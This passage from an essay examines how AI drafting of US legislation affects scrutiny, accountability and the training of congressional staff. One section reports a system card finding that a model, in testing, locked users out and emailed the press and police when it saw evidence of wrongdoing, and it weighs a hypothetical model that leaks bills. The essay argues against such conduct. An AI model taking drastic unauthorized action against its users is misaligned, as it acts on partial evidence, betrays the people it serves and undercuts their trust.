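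The obvious reply is that a bill, unlike a plot, has to become public. It needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Rivals and journalists can read it before it becomes law, and courts can review it afterward. AI strengthens this reply, because anyone can now ask a model to look for favors in a published bill. Outsiders were already quick to respond, even without an official release. Politico published Anthropic's draft on a Friday, and Mowshowitz had written about it by Saturday.

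I find this reply convincing for a bill that sits in public for weeks. It works less well when leaders release the final text a few hours before the vote, as they did with the stimulus in 2009. Courts can't make up for the lost time, because they can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and they can strike down a law for being unconstitutional but not for being unwise. Outsiders also can't read a bill before its release, so the warnings that AI drafting puts most at risk are the early ones, which come while the text is still private and people can change it without a public fight.

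In Congress this is still mostly a risk, because large bills continue to pass through many hands.

### Whether a model would raise the alarm

If AI does the work of the people who might have objected, perhaps it could object too. Developers have seen models do more than object. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model was tested, Anthropic wrote that the model frequently took drastic action when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. This could include locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement.

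Anthropic advised customers to be careful with instructions that invite a model to act boldly, and its later system cards have treated unprompted reporting as a behavior to watch for. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants its models to behave, the company asks the model to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Its reasons are that the model's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has not prepared for such reports.

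These are good reasons. A model often sees only part of a situation, and someone could feed it forged documents to trigger a false report. If congressional offices held 200,000 drafting conversations a year and a model wrongly reported one in a thousand, it would make 200 false accusations a year. Customers would also stop trusting a product that might send their documents to the police.

Most alarming clauses in legislation break no law. To warn the public about Patriot Act II, a model would have had to judge that a lawful proposal was bad enough to justify betraying the people writing it. No party would knowingly use a chatbot that leaked bills it disagreed with. A developer that trained a model to leak bills would also gain a great deal of influence over which proposals survived, and some developers lobby Congress on bills that affect their own business.

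A model can still refuse to write a clause or tell the user why it is dangerous. This resembles the aide's private objection, and it could help if the user hasn't noticed the problem. But the warning goes only to the person who asked for the clause, so if that person wants the clause anyway, nobody else learns of the objection.

### Prompt logs

Drafting with a chatbot may leave a better record than drafting with people. A conversation between an aide and a lawyer usually leaves only their memories and perhaps some notes. A prompt log, the saved record of what a user typed and what the model answered, could show who asked for a clause, what it was supposed to do and whether the model warned about it. If the tax-return clause of 2004 had come from a chatbot, the log might have shown within minutes whether anyone meant to let aides read people's tax returns.

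The public has no general right to see such logs. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, does not apply to Congress, and by custom members own the papers of their personal offices. The act covers executive agencies, but they can often withhold records of internal deliberation, including drafts. A log would most likely become public because a member released it, an investigation obtained it or someone leaked it.

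A leaked log of AI drafting could reveal more than a leaked bill. The person who leaked Patriot Act II provided the text but not the discussions behind it, whereas a log could include both. Depending on how the office had set up the service, technical staff or employees of the AI company who had no part in the drafting might also have access to the log. A committee chair would have less ability to choose some of these people for their loyalty. But they would also be less likely to recognize a suspicious clause, and they would have little reason to look for one before the vote.

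A log can mislead as well. It would leave out a phone call in which a lobbyist asked for the clause, and a politician could release only the flattering parts. Staff who expect their logs to become public will write more guarded prompts, just as Linsky's policymakers wrote less down. They might instead use a personal account or delete the conversation. A conversation with colleagues is harder to erase because they may remember it.

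## Who answers for the text

A warning about a bill helps only until the bill passes. After that, the people who worked on it can still explain where a provision came from and why it is there. To hold someone answerable, others must be able to identify them, question them and make them face consequences, and a person may meet some of these conditions but not others. A lobbyist may know exactly what a clause is for, but nobody can question the lobbyist if their name never comes out. A member who sponsored a bill without reading it is easy to identify and vote out, but may be unable to explain section 12.

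### From the aide to the voters

Hardly anyone in Congress meets all of these conditions for a whole bill. Instead, each person who works on the text answers to somebody else.

| Who | Who can question them | What they can usually explain | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal aide | The member | What the office asked for and why | The member can fire them |
| Committee staffer | The chair or senior minority member they work for | What the negotiators agreed and what a clause is for | The person they work for can fire them |
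| Legislative counsel | The client who requested the draft, and the head of the office | What the words do and how they fit existing law | The head of the office can dismiss them |
| Agency official who supplied wording | Their superiors, and committees that call them to testify | Why the agency wanted the change | Superiors can discipline them |
| Member | Voters, reporters and colleagues | Why they sponsored the bill or voted for it | Voters can remove them, and the chamber can censure or expel them |

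The people who know most about the text answer to the fewest people. The House's lawyers, for example, must keep their dealings with a client confidential. A member who finds an odd clause in a colleague's bill can't call the lawyer who wrote it and ask who wanted it. The member has to ask the colleague, who can ask the lawyer. Voters have even less access, since they can remove a member but can't question the aide who knew what the clause was for. An outsider's question has to be passed down to whoever knows the answer, and the answer has to be passed back up. In 2007 this whole process happened in public.

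### The US attorneys clause of 2006

The 93 US attorneys are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Under a 1986 law, the attorney general could fill a vacancy for 120 days, after which the local federal court chose the replacement. The time limit gave the administration a reason to send the Senate a nominee.

In March 2006 Congress renewed the Patriot Act, and section 502 of the new law removed the time limit and the court's role. An interim US attorney could now stay until the Senate confirmed a permanent one, so an administration could avoid confirmation by never nominating anybody. Few senators seem to have noticed until the Justice Department started dismissing US attorneys. Dianne Feinstein of California heard about the dismissals in early January 2007. She calculated that the attorney general might now fill as many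 as 21 of the posts without Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous-Consent Request--S. 214* (2007).

Feinstein raised the matter with Arlen Specter, the Republican who had chaired the Judiciary Committee when Congress negotiated the renewal. Specter told a hearing in February that he had not heard of the change until she raised it. According to his remarks in Talking Points Memo's *Specter*, he then asked his chief counsel, Michael O'Neill, who told him that the Justice Department had requested the clause and that Brett Tolman, then a lawyer on the committee's staff, had handled it. O'Neill also passed on Tolman's reasons, which were that a court in South Dakota had appointed someone who did not qualify for the post, and that some courts doubted the separation of powers allowed them to choose prosecutors at all.

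Government Executive's *Senators weigh PATRIOT Act attorney provision* (2007) reported that Specter said he would support restoring the old rule. Congress repealed the clause in June 2007. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *An Investigation into the Removal of Nine U.S. Attorneys in 2006* (2008) confirmed that Congress had made the original change at the Department's request.

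Within a few weeks, Specter, who had known nothing about the clause, could say who had asked for it, who had handled it and what reasons they had given. He needed only to ask one person, who knew whom to ask next. Talking Points Memo first described Tolman as a Justice Department employee, then corrected the error. Tolman had been a committee aide, so Specter could not treat the clause as something the executive branch had done entirely behind his back.

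However, the people involved did not keep the clause out of the law, even though the text had been public for about three months before Congress acted on it. Feinstein said the clause went in "unbeknownst to any of us," but Patrick Leahy, the committee's senior Democrat at the time, said he had objected through his staff, without success.

Nobody suffered much for it afterward either. The Justice Department's *Fact Sheet* lists Tolman among the 15 people the president nominated as US attorneys after the law changed. He was nominated in the usual way, so he did not need the clause. The explanation was also incomplete, because it covered what the Department had told the committee but not whether officials already hoped to avoid the Senate. In Arkansas, the attorney general removed a prosecutor whose performance the Department did not fault, then gave an interim post to Tim Griffin, who had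 worked for the president's adviser Karl Rove.

If Tolman had asked a chatbot to write the clause, little would have changed, because he would still have known who wanted it and why. But suppose an aide had asked a model to tidy up the rules on interim appointments, and the model's draft had left out the 120-day limit. O'Neill could still have found the aide, but the aide might only have been able to tell him that nobody had noticed the omission. Even if the draft had been flawless as legal writing and identical to the clause Congress passed, there would have been no reason behind the change for O'Neill to report.

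### "Claude responded"

On June 24, 2026, a summary of Representative Luna's proposed amendment to the annual defense bill appeared in the House Rules Committee's public record. The amendment would have the Pentagon designate its work at the southwest border as a named operation. The summary contained four question marks, the words "Claude responded," and a timestamp that someone in Luna's office had pasted in from a chatbot.

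Luna first wrote on X that this was "not a shocker," since most staff use AI, and that she had told hers to double-check. *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI* (Griffing, 2026) reports that she later edited the post to say her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. In another post, reproduced by The Advocate (2026), she called the text "an AI summary" and insisted that nobody drafts legislation with AI, because all House bill text comes from legislative counsel. She also told a reporter that submitting AI-drafted legislation was illegal.

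Congressional aides have described writing amendments with AI. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer found that neither the law nor House rules prevented staff from using AI to write legislative materials. The "formatting only" track also lets text skip legal review.

Still, her main claim, that AI did not write the amendment itself, is plausible. The stray text included a note that the amendment was "Identical to H.R. 100" from the previous Congress. If the note was accurate, the wording probably dated from about January 2023, when members introduced the first bills of that Congress and ChatGPT was only weeks old.

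The staffer made the mistake, but the amendment carried Luna's name, and she was the one reporters questioned. She teased her staff and told the Post she was "not gonna knock him for that." The stray line was removed from the office's summary, and the AI Incident Database recorded the episode as *Incident 1641* (2026). The Post found nobody who knew of either chamber formally disciplining a staffer over AI, and Luna's staffer had not broken a rule.

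This was a far smaller matter than the 2006 clause, because an amendment summary has no legal force. Senators in 2007 wanted to know why the clause was there, while the public argument in 2026 was almost entirely about whether the office had used AI. The staffer may have fully understood the amendment, but the published accounts don't show anyone asking them what it would do.

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, had proposed a disclosure rule for the same defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jacobs, 2026) would require Defense Department officials to reveal whether and how they had used generative AI in any report or briefing for Congress. Members could then decide which parts of a report to question more closely. Luna's colleagues learned about the use of AI in her summary only by accident.

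### When an aide and a senator count as one

For some purposes, American law already treats members of Congress and their aides as a single person. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects what members say in debate, providing that they "shall not be questioned in any other Place." In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to some of their aides' work.

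On the night of June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel convened his subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. He placed all 47 volumes in the public record. Leonard Rodberg, who had joined his staff that day, helped him. A federal grand jury investigating the papers' release subpoenaed Rodberg, and the government argued that the Speech or Debate Clause protected only senators and representatives.

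The Court disagreed. It reasoned that members could not do their work without aides, so the law had to treat the aides as the members' "alter egos." Otherwise the executive branch could intimidate a senator by targeting the staff. But the protection covers only acts that would be legislative if the member did them, so Rodberg could still face questions about a plan to have a private publisher print the papers. The privilege belongs to the senator, who can waive it.

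A grand jury generally can't make an aide explain a clause the aide drafted for a member, so an explanation is available mainly when the member wants one. In 2007 Specter could ask his own counsel for an explanation, but a prosecutor probably could not have forced Tolman to discuss his work on the clause if Specter had objected.

No court appears to have applied *Gravel* to a chatbot. The decision's reasoning depends on what members need in order to legislate, which suggests it would cover at least some of an office's prompts. A prosecutor who can't ask an aide how a bill came about should not be able to get that information from the aide's saved chatbot conversations. Copies on an AI company's servers are a harder case. Federal appeals courts already disagree about whether the Clause protects legislative documents from disclosure or only limits their use as evidence.

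The idea of an alter ego fits software less well. The Court extended the privilege to aides because the government could threaten them with prosecution. The government can't threaten a chatbot, though it can pressure the company that runs one.

In *Gravel*, the Court treated a member and an aide as one person for the purpose of immunity, but it did not suppose that the member knew everything the aide knew. Specter and Tolman would have counted as one person under the Speech or Debate Clause, and Specter still had to find out what Tolman had done. The case therefore does not support the argument that replacing the aide with software changes nothing because the member and the aide were always one person.

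### Blame for the person who checked

When an AI draft goes wrong, an office may blame the aide who was supposed to check it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes this happening in accidents with automated machines. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, even after having little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

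One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and control returned from the automatic system to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems. The pilots misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later. American news reports stressed the pilots' failure, and a typical one didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and was already replacing the parts. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

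Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered none. The patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

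An aide could end up in the pilots' position. Suppose an office adopts AI drafting and tells a 23-year-old aide to check the results. A 200-page bill arrives at nine in the evening, and the office has to file it at nine the next morning. At three minutes a page, one reading takes ten hours, not counting time to check the older laws the bill amends. Months later someone discovers that the bill cut off benefits for a group of veterans, and the office announces that a staffer failed to double-check. The aide had almost no chance of catching the mistake. The office does not mention the senior staff who chose the tool and set the deadline, although they had more control.

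Elish's concept doesn't fit every aide who misses an error. It is fair to blame an aide who chose to use a chatbot, had a week to read the draft and could have sent it to legislative counsel, because that aide had real control. Luna's staffer could easily have deleted the stray words, yet faced only light consequences.

Aides took the blame for other people's wording before AI. Richard Efford took it for the IRS's wording of the 2004 tax-return clause. He had far more control than the aide in the example, though, because the clause was his idea.

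AI changes how often an aide will check text without having worked out the policy behind it. To assign blame for a mistake fairly, an office would have to ask whether the aide had the time and knowledge to find it, and whether the aide could have refused to approve the draft.

### The member was always responsible

Norma Torres, a member of the House committee that oversees the chamber's operations, told Politico that responsibility for a bill rests with members and their staff, and "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot," according to The Next Web. Many people would hold only the members responsible, because voters elect them and only they vote on bills. On this view, AI drafting doesn't change who is responsible. Reporters accused Specter of slipping in the US attorneys clause, although he had not known it was there, and they would presumably have accused him if a chatbot had written it.

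That is right about blame, and a member who can't use the chatbot as an excuse has a reason to have somebody check its work. The threat of blame is weak for any single clause, though. Specter did not face voters again until 2010, three years after Congress repealed his clause. Even in a House race, a voter has one vote to judge two years of legislation.

But a member can accept the blame for a clause without being able to explain it. Specter could report what had happened in South Dakota, so senators could decide whether that problem justified the change. If nobody had known the reason for the clause, Congress could still have repealed it, but would have had to guess whether repeal would bring back a problem the clause had been solving.

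The member could ask the model for a reason, and it would probably give a good one. For the 2006 clause, a current model would very likely cite the separation of powers, as Tolman did. But its answer would be an argument for the clause, not evidence of how the clause got into the bill. Tolman made a claim about what the Department had wanted, and senators could compare it with what the Department told them. People also make up respectable reasons after the fact, but questioning the others involved can expose a false account.

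A member who understands the text doesn't need anyone else to explain it, and AI can help her understand it. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator who found a California law through an AI model, was probably better able to explain her bill than Specter was to explain section 502. She had no staff to ask, but she had chosen the law she was copying. A member can understand her own bill far more easily than a defense bill with hundreds of amendments from other people.

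## How expert staff are trained and lost

A member of Congress who wants a clause explained usually depends on someone who has spent years learning that area of law. Congress trains most of these people itself, and for decades before AI it was losing them or cutting their jobs. AI could add to the loss by doing the easy work that beginners learn from.

### Seven years to train a drafter

The House drafting office recruits recent law graduates and lawyers with experience elsewhere, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Career Opportunities*. In *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, Ballou (2020) told House appropriators how the office trains them. For two years, a new lawyer drafts under the close supervision of experienced colleagues, starting with simple requests and moving on to harder ones. The lawyer then joins a team that covers a particular subject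 and has a mentor there for at least another year. Training in Medicare, Medicaid and tax takes considerably longer. The office estimated that a drafter generally needs about seven years to become competent.

This training takes up a lot of senior lawyers' time. In 2019 at least 25 of the office's lawyers, about 45% of the legal staff, served as tutors. Ballou (2024) said that each new lawyer typically has two trainers. His successor, Burke, calls the result a "training bottleneck." The lawyers who know a subject best have to both draft in it and teach it, so an overworked team has the least time to train new people when it most needs them.

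When senior lawyers leave, the office loses people who both draft and teach. Seventeen lawyers left between August 2016 and December 2019, including ten who had each served roughly 30 years or more. Four more, with a combined 52 years of drafting experience, left in 2023. Burke's quickest remedy was to rehire former staff. Of the 11 lawyers due to join in fiscal 2025, four had worked in the office before, so they could draft immediately and train the others.

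### More lawyers with less experience

Burke told appropriators in 2025 that the office had 55% more lawyers than in 2018 but that their years of experience had decreased. His figures show that average experience fell, but multiplying that average by the number of lawyers shows that their combined experience rose.

| House drafting lawyers | 2018 | April 2025 | Reported March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
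| Lawyers | 47 | 73 | 78 |
| Average experience | 15.5 years | 12.1 years | about 11.2 years |
| Combined experience | about 730 years | about 880 years | about 880 years |
| Share with under ten years' service | 40% | 56% | 58% |
| Lawyers with ten years or more | about 28 | about 32 | about 33 |

The last column relies on The Next Web's account of Burke's 2026 testimony, which says average experience has fallen 22% since the 116th Congress. Ballou's figure for the first year of that Congress was 14.4 years, which implies a new average of about 11.2 years.

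So the average fell mostly because the office hired many beginners. It has slightly more lawyers with a decade of service than in 2018, but their ratio to less experienced colleagues has fallen from about 3:2 to about 3:4. If each beginner still needs two trainers, that ratio is a bigger problem than the average.

The combined total also doesn't show losses in particular subjects. Ballou described the office's coverage of federal law as broad "but without a deep bench." If a tax drafter with 35 years of experience retires, hiring seven lawyers with five years each in other fields keeps the total the same, but they can't do that drafter's job.

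### Teaching aides to read a bill

The office also trains people who will never work there. Aides learn to read and explain legislation mainly in drafting sessions with its lawyers.

The office also teaches an in-person course, Leg Counsel 201, which more than 400 House staffers took between January 2023 and April 2024. Burke planned a more advanced one. A class can explain how an amendment to an existing statute works, but it is less likely to teach aides what is wrong with their own bills.

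Many of those who learn the work don't stay long. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* counts more than 5,750 interns who worked in members' offices in 2025. Those offices had about one intern for every ten staff members in 2020 and about two in 2025. Interns and other non-permanent staff make up about 19% of the House's workforce capacity, nearly as much as legislative staff, at 21%. An intern who learns to read a bill in March may be back at college in September. Some return as aides, but the House can't easily tell how many do or how long aides stay. Awan (2026), a former director of strategy at the House, told appropriators that members and staff have no shared understanding of how careers there progress or where staff are likely to leave.

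### The "formatting only" track

Burke's "formatting only" track is for clients who don't want the lawyers to review their text. He explained that sorting these requests out early leaves the lawyers more time for clients who want a review.

The practice predated Burke's track. Ballou said in 2020 that members sometimes asked the office to skip its usual service, or needed a bill faster than the lawyers could review it. Paralegals then formatted the text with little supervision from a lawyer. He called this "not an insignificant part of our work" and thought it took resources away from legal work. Burke's track turned this awkward exception into a regular option, which was a reasonable way to save the lawyers' time.

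The option was safer before chatbots, because whoever supplied the text had to know roughly how statutes work. The office's formatting now makes a chatbot's draft look like every other bill, so a reader can't tell from the page whether a House lawyer examined it.

Some of these bills will get a legal check later. Ballou testified that when a committee approves a bill, the office reviews it for technical legal problems as it prepares the official version. That would catch a wrong citation, but it wouldn't cover floor amendments or text that leaders add after the committee has finished. The review also comes too late to help the sponsor work out the policy.

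Burke's 2025 statement doesn't give the number of requests that use the track. The number of versions per draft might show whether the office is having fewer conversations with clients. In 2019 its lawyers produced 85,909 versions of 26,928 drafts, or about 3.2 versions of each. Ballou regarded several versions as a sign that a client was refining the policy, and very few as a sign of formatting with little legal work. Too many could mean that the client couldn't decide. If the number of versions per draft fell sharply as aides began to draft with AI, the aides' first drafts might have improved, or the aides might have stopped discussing the policy with a lawyer.

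### Fewer specialists since the 1970s

Congress was short of experts before anyone could draft a bill with a chatbot. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck told the House that staff had fallen by 40% on committees and by 45% at the research, audit and budget agencies. The loss of committee staff matters more for who understands a bill.

House committees employed more than 2,000 people in 1978 and 1,170 in 2023, according to Congressional Research Service figures in a Roll Call article that Claremont McKenna College reproduces. But the House as a whole had an estimated 8,831 staff in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, and party leaders' staffs roughly quadrupled. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* describes a shift of staff from committees to members' personal offices. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin,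 2023) reports the same shift in the Senate.

A member's personal aide may cover health, farming and defense in the same week. Committee staff can work on one subject for years and see what happened to the last bill on it. They have no equivalent of the drafting office's two-year apprenticeship, so they learn mostly on the job. With fewer committee jobs, Congress has fewer places for specialists to develop. TaxProf Blog cites research by the law professor George Yin, who found that committee staff declined after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. The decline was particularly sharp at Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee.

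The 45% figure covers 1975 to 2015, and Federal News Network notes that the biggest change was at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and programs. Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017) gives the yearly numbers. Between 1990 and 2015, the GAO shrank from 5,066 employees to 2,989, and the Congressional Research Service from 797 to 609. The Congressional Budget Office grew slightly, from 226 to 235. The GAO accounts for more than 90% of the jobs the three agencies lost over those years.

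GAO auditors know which programs failed and why, which is useful to anyone writing the next law. But they don't normally read bills before the vote, so the 45% figure overstates the loss of people who do. The cuts may continue. Roll Call reported in May 2026 that the House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would cut the GAO's funding by a quarter.

### Whether AI takes the work people learn on

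The people most worried about AI's effect on expertise think a drafting office could lose its expertise without dismissing anyone. New drafters learn on simple requests, which are the ones an aide can most easily give to a chatbot. Experienced lawyers would go on working, and would probably use AI well because they had learned to draft without it. Their successors would spend their early years checking text they had not worked out themselves. The office's output might look the same for a decade, until the experienced lawyers retired and few people remained who could tell a good draft from one that only looked good.

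The loss of training could begin with work like the Congressional Research Service's bill summaries. According to FedScoop, the Service's director told a House committee that AI was not ready to replace staff and that the Service mostly needed help summarizing bills that never reach the floor. Mistakes in those summaries do little harm, which makes them a sensible task for AI but also good practice for new analysts.

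The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The clinics then randomly assigned each colonoscopy, by its date, to be done with or without AI. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months after it.

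The comparison between the two periods was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed. The clinics performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and hurried doctors may miss more. The doctors were also experienced, so the study concerns the loss of a skill they already had, whereas the worry about drafters is mainly that beginners will never acquire the skill. Spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task, unlike finding out what a member wants from a tax credit.

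The main evidence on entry-level jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, a large American payroll company. The November 2025 version found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. The first version, in August, had put the fall at 13%. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic.

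In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) detected no meaningful effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Both papers cover a period before the models of 2026, and neither measures what anyone learned.

Contrary to the pattern in the American payroll data, the House drafting office has hired more beginners since chatbots appeared. Members' offices have also taken on more interns. If AI harms the training of legislative staff, it will probably be because junior staff do less of the work that used to teach them, which payroll records can't show.

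No published study appears to have measured whether legislative staff who draft with AI learn less. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays Politico's report that aides who draft with AI don't have to learn an issue as deeply. Roy Lee, the Guernsey drafter, noticed the same thing in himself. These observations come from people who know the work, but they can't show how common the problem is. The survey of state legislative staff reported by The Economist covered AI use but not skill.

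### AI as a tutor

AI might instead make training faster. A new drafter could practice on hundreds of old bills, with a model playing an aide who hasn't decided whether a credit should be refundable. The model could correct basic errors before a senior lawyer saw the draft, which would ease the bottleneck. Burke expects shorter backlogs to give his office more time for drafting sessions and teaching. A tool that saved the lawyers time could therefore also help aides.

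*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The least experienced workers improved the most. When the software went down, workers who had used it still did better than they had before using it, which suggests that they had learned from it. But customers raise many of the same problems repeatedly, and a support worker finds out within minutes whether an answer worked, whereas a drafter may wait years for a court to find the flaw in a definition.

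The design of an AI tool can greatly affect how much its users learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than students who practiced without AI, but scored 17% lower on a subsequent exam where no one had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but did not raise exam scores above those of the students who had practiced without AI.

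Congressional aides mostly have ordinary chatbots rather than tutoring ones, and when they have a deadline that afternoon, they will want an answer rather than a hint. Noveck told the House that it had no institution-wide AI training and recommended specialized drafting instruction for committee lawyers. The drafting office could more easily use AI as a tutor because it already has trainers and a reason to want its recruits to learn. Beginners could write a first draft alone, then compare it with a model's and explain the differences to a senior lawyer.

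If the House stopped training drafters because it expected AI to replace them, it would find that decision hard to reverse. A lawyer who joins the office in 2026 will not be fully competent until about 2033, and models may well draft better than any person by then. But if the House changed its mind, it would need seven years to produce new drafters, and it would need experienced ones to teach them.

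## Whether human intermediaries did the job well

The loss of expert staff matters less if they were never very good at protecting members from bad bills. Staff often understood the text and told members what they needed to know, but the exceptions are large enough to change the baseline against which AI is compared.

Experienced staff seem to make members better at lawmaking. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, studied House members' staffs from 1994 to 2013. Members with more experienced legislative aides advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have the power to use good staff well, and to the newest members, who know the least themselves. But a bill can advance even if most of the members who vote for it don't understand it.

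### What aides think voters want

An aide who briefs a member on a long bill has to leave most of it out. One reason to mention a provision is that constituents would care about it, so the aide needs a reasonably accurate idea of what they think.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested this in August 2016 by surveying chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides who usually turn an office's information into advice on how to vote. The 101 respondents, from 91 offices, guessed what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies.

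The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion, drawn mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people. Too few of them lived in any one district to give a reliable local figure, so the researchers worked out how opinion varied between different kinds of people, then adjusted for the mix of people in each district.

| Policy | Actual support across districts and states | Aides' guesses |
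|---|---|---|
| Background checks for gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50–82% | 78% of aides guessed too low |
| Higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low |
| More infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low, and nearly every Republican aide too high |

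Congressional aides often misjudged public opinion by a wide margin. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, Republican aides on average overestimated support for the conservative position by 20 to 49 percentage points, depending on the policy. Democratic aides overestimated it by 5 to 11 points on four of the policies and underestimated it by 24 points on the Affordable Care Act.

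The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but those who had been there longest guessed voters' views no better than newcomers did. As staff become less experienced, Congress may therefore lose legal knowledge without its aides getting any worse at judging what voters want. Fear of losing an election didn't make aides much more accurate either. Even those who expected their member to win by only two points were wrong by about 43 points on background checks for gun buyers.

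Aides' misjudgments of support for a policy varied with their own opinions, differing by 17 to 36 points between those who favored it and those who opposed it. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups made larger errors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not fully separate the influence of business from that of conservatism, because most of the business groups they asked about were also conservative. The correlation also does not show that the groups caused the errors.

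The same survey included two experiments designed to give better evidence about causes. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a pending bill, and the researchers randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when the writers were described only as constituents.

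The other experiment measured donors' influence without asking any aide to admit to it. Half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. Each aide reported only how many items applied. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, and the difference implies that about 45% of aides had changed their thinking after speaking with a donor. The sample was so small, however, that the true share could be almost anything from zero to nearly all.

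Fewer than one in ten of the aides invited took part in the survey, and Democrats were overrepresented. The researchers' estimates of public opinion also contain errors, though probably not large enough to explain the aides' mistakes of 40 points.

The survey didn't test whether aides understand bills. A legislative director may know exactly what a clause on gun sales would do and still leave it out of the briefing because they wrongly assume voters would like it. That mistake isn't evidence against the lawyers who write the text, but it weakens the idea that a member with capable aides will hear about whatever matters to constituents.

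### Power without election

Voters do not elect congressional staff, however well staff judge what voters want. Michael Malbin's *Unelected Representatives* (1980) is the classic complaint about this. Malbin concluded from fieldwork in the 1970s that some staff faithfully stood in for their members, while many others pursued their own projects and shaped legislation in meaningful ways. According to Good Authority, Tom Harkin, a former Democratic senator from Iowa, used to joke that senators were "a constitutional impediment to the smooth functioning of staff."

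Malbin was writing after a boom in congressional hiring, which Land documents in *Parliamentary Book Shelf*, a 1981 review of the book. Committee staffs had grown almost eightfold in about three decades, and personal staffs fivefold. Congress had 23,528 staff, while Canada's legislature, the next most heavily staffed, had about 3,300.

Malbin accepted that staff made each member more effective but asked whether they made Congress as a whole work better. Many members wanted staff who could win them publicity by putting new issues on the agenda, and almost everybody wanted relief from a growing workload. These aims conflict because an aide who develops a new issue for one member creates work for the rest. Chatbots could have the same effect if every office uses them to produce more bills for the others to deal with.

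A member who questioned a model directly would depend less on what an aide chose to pass on, which might ease Malbin's worry. But so far, the heaviest users in Congress are staff. One press secretary interviewed for the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer saves three or four hours a week with AI, while her boss doesn't use it. If that is typical, AI is mainly adding to what unelected staff can do in a member's name. The 2006 clause on US attorneys showed that they could already do a lot.

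### Two surprises in the 2025 budget law

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages, which President Trump called the "big, beautiful bill." Two of its pages would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on X that she had not known about this moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so her vote could have defeated it.

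Greene blamed the timetable, saying that members don't get the full text until very close to the vote, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill* (2025). That may be true of the complete bill, but this clause had been public for 11 days. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff set it out in a memo published on May 11.

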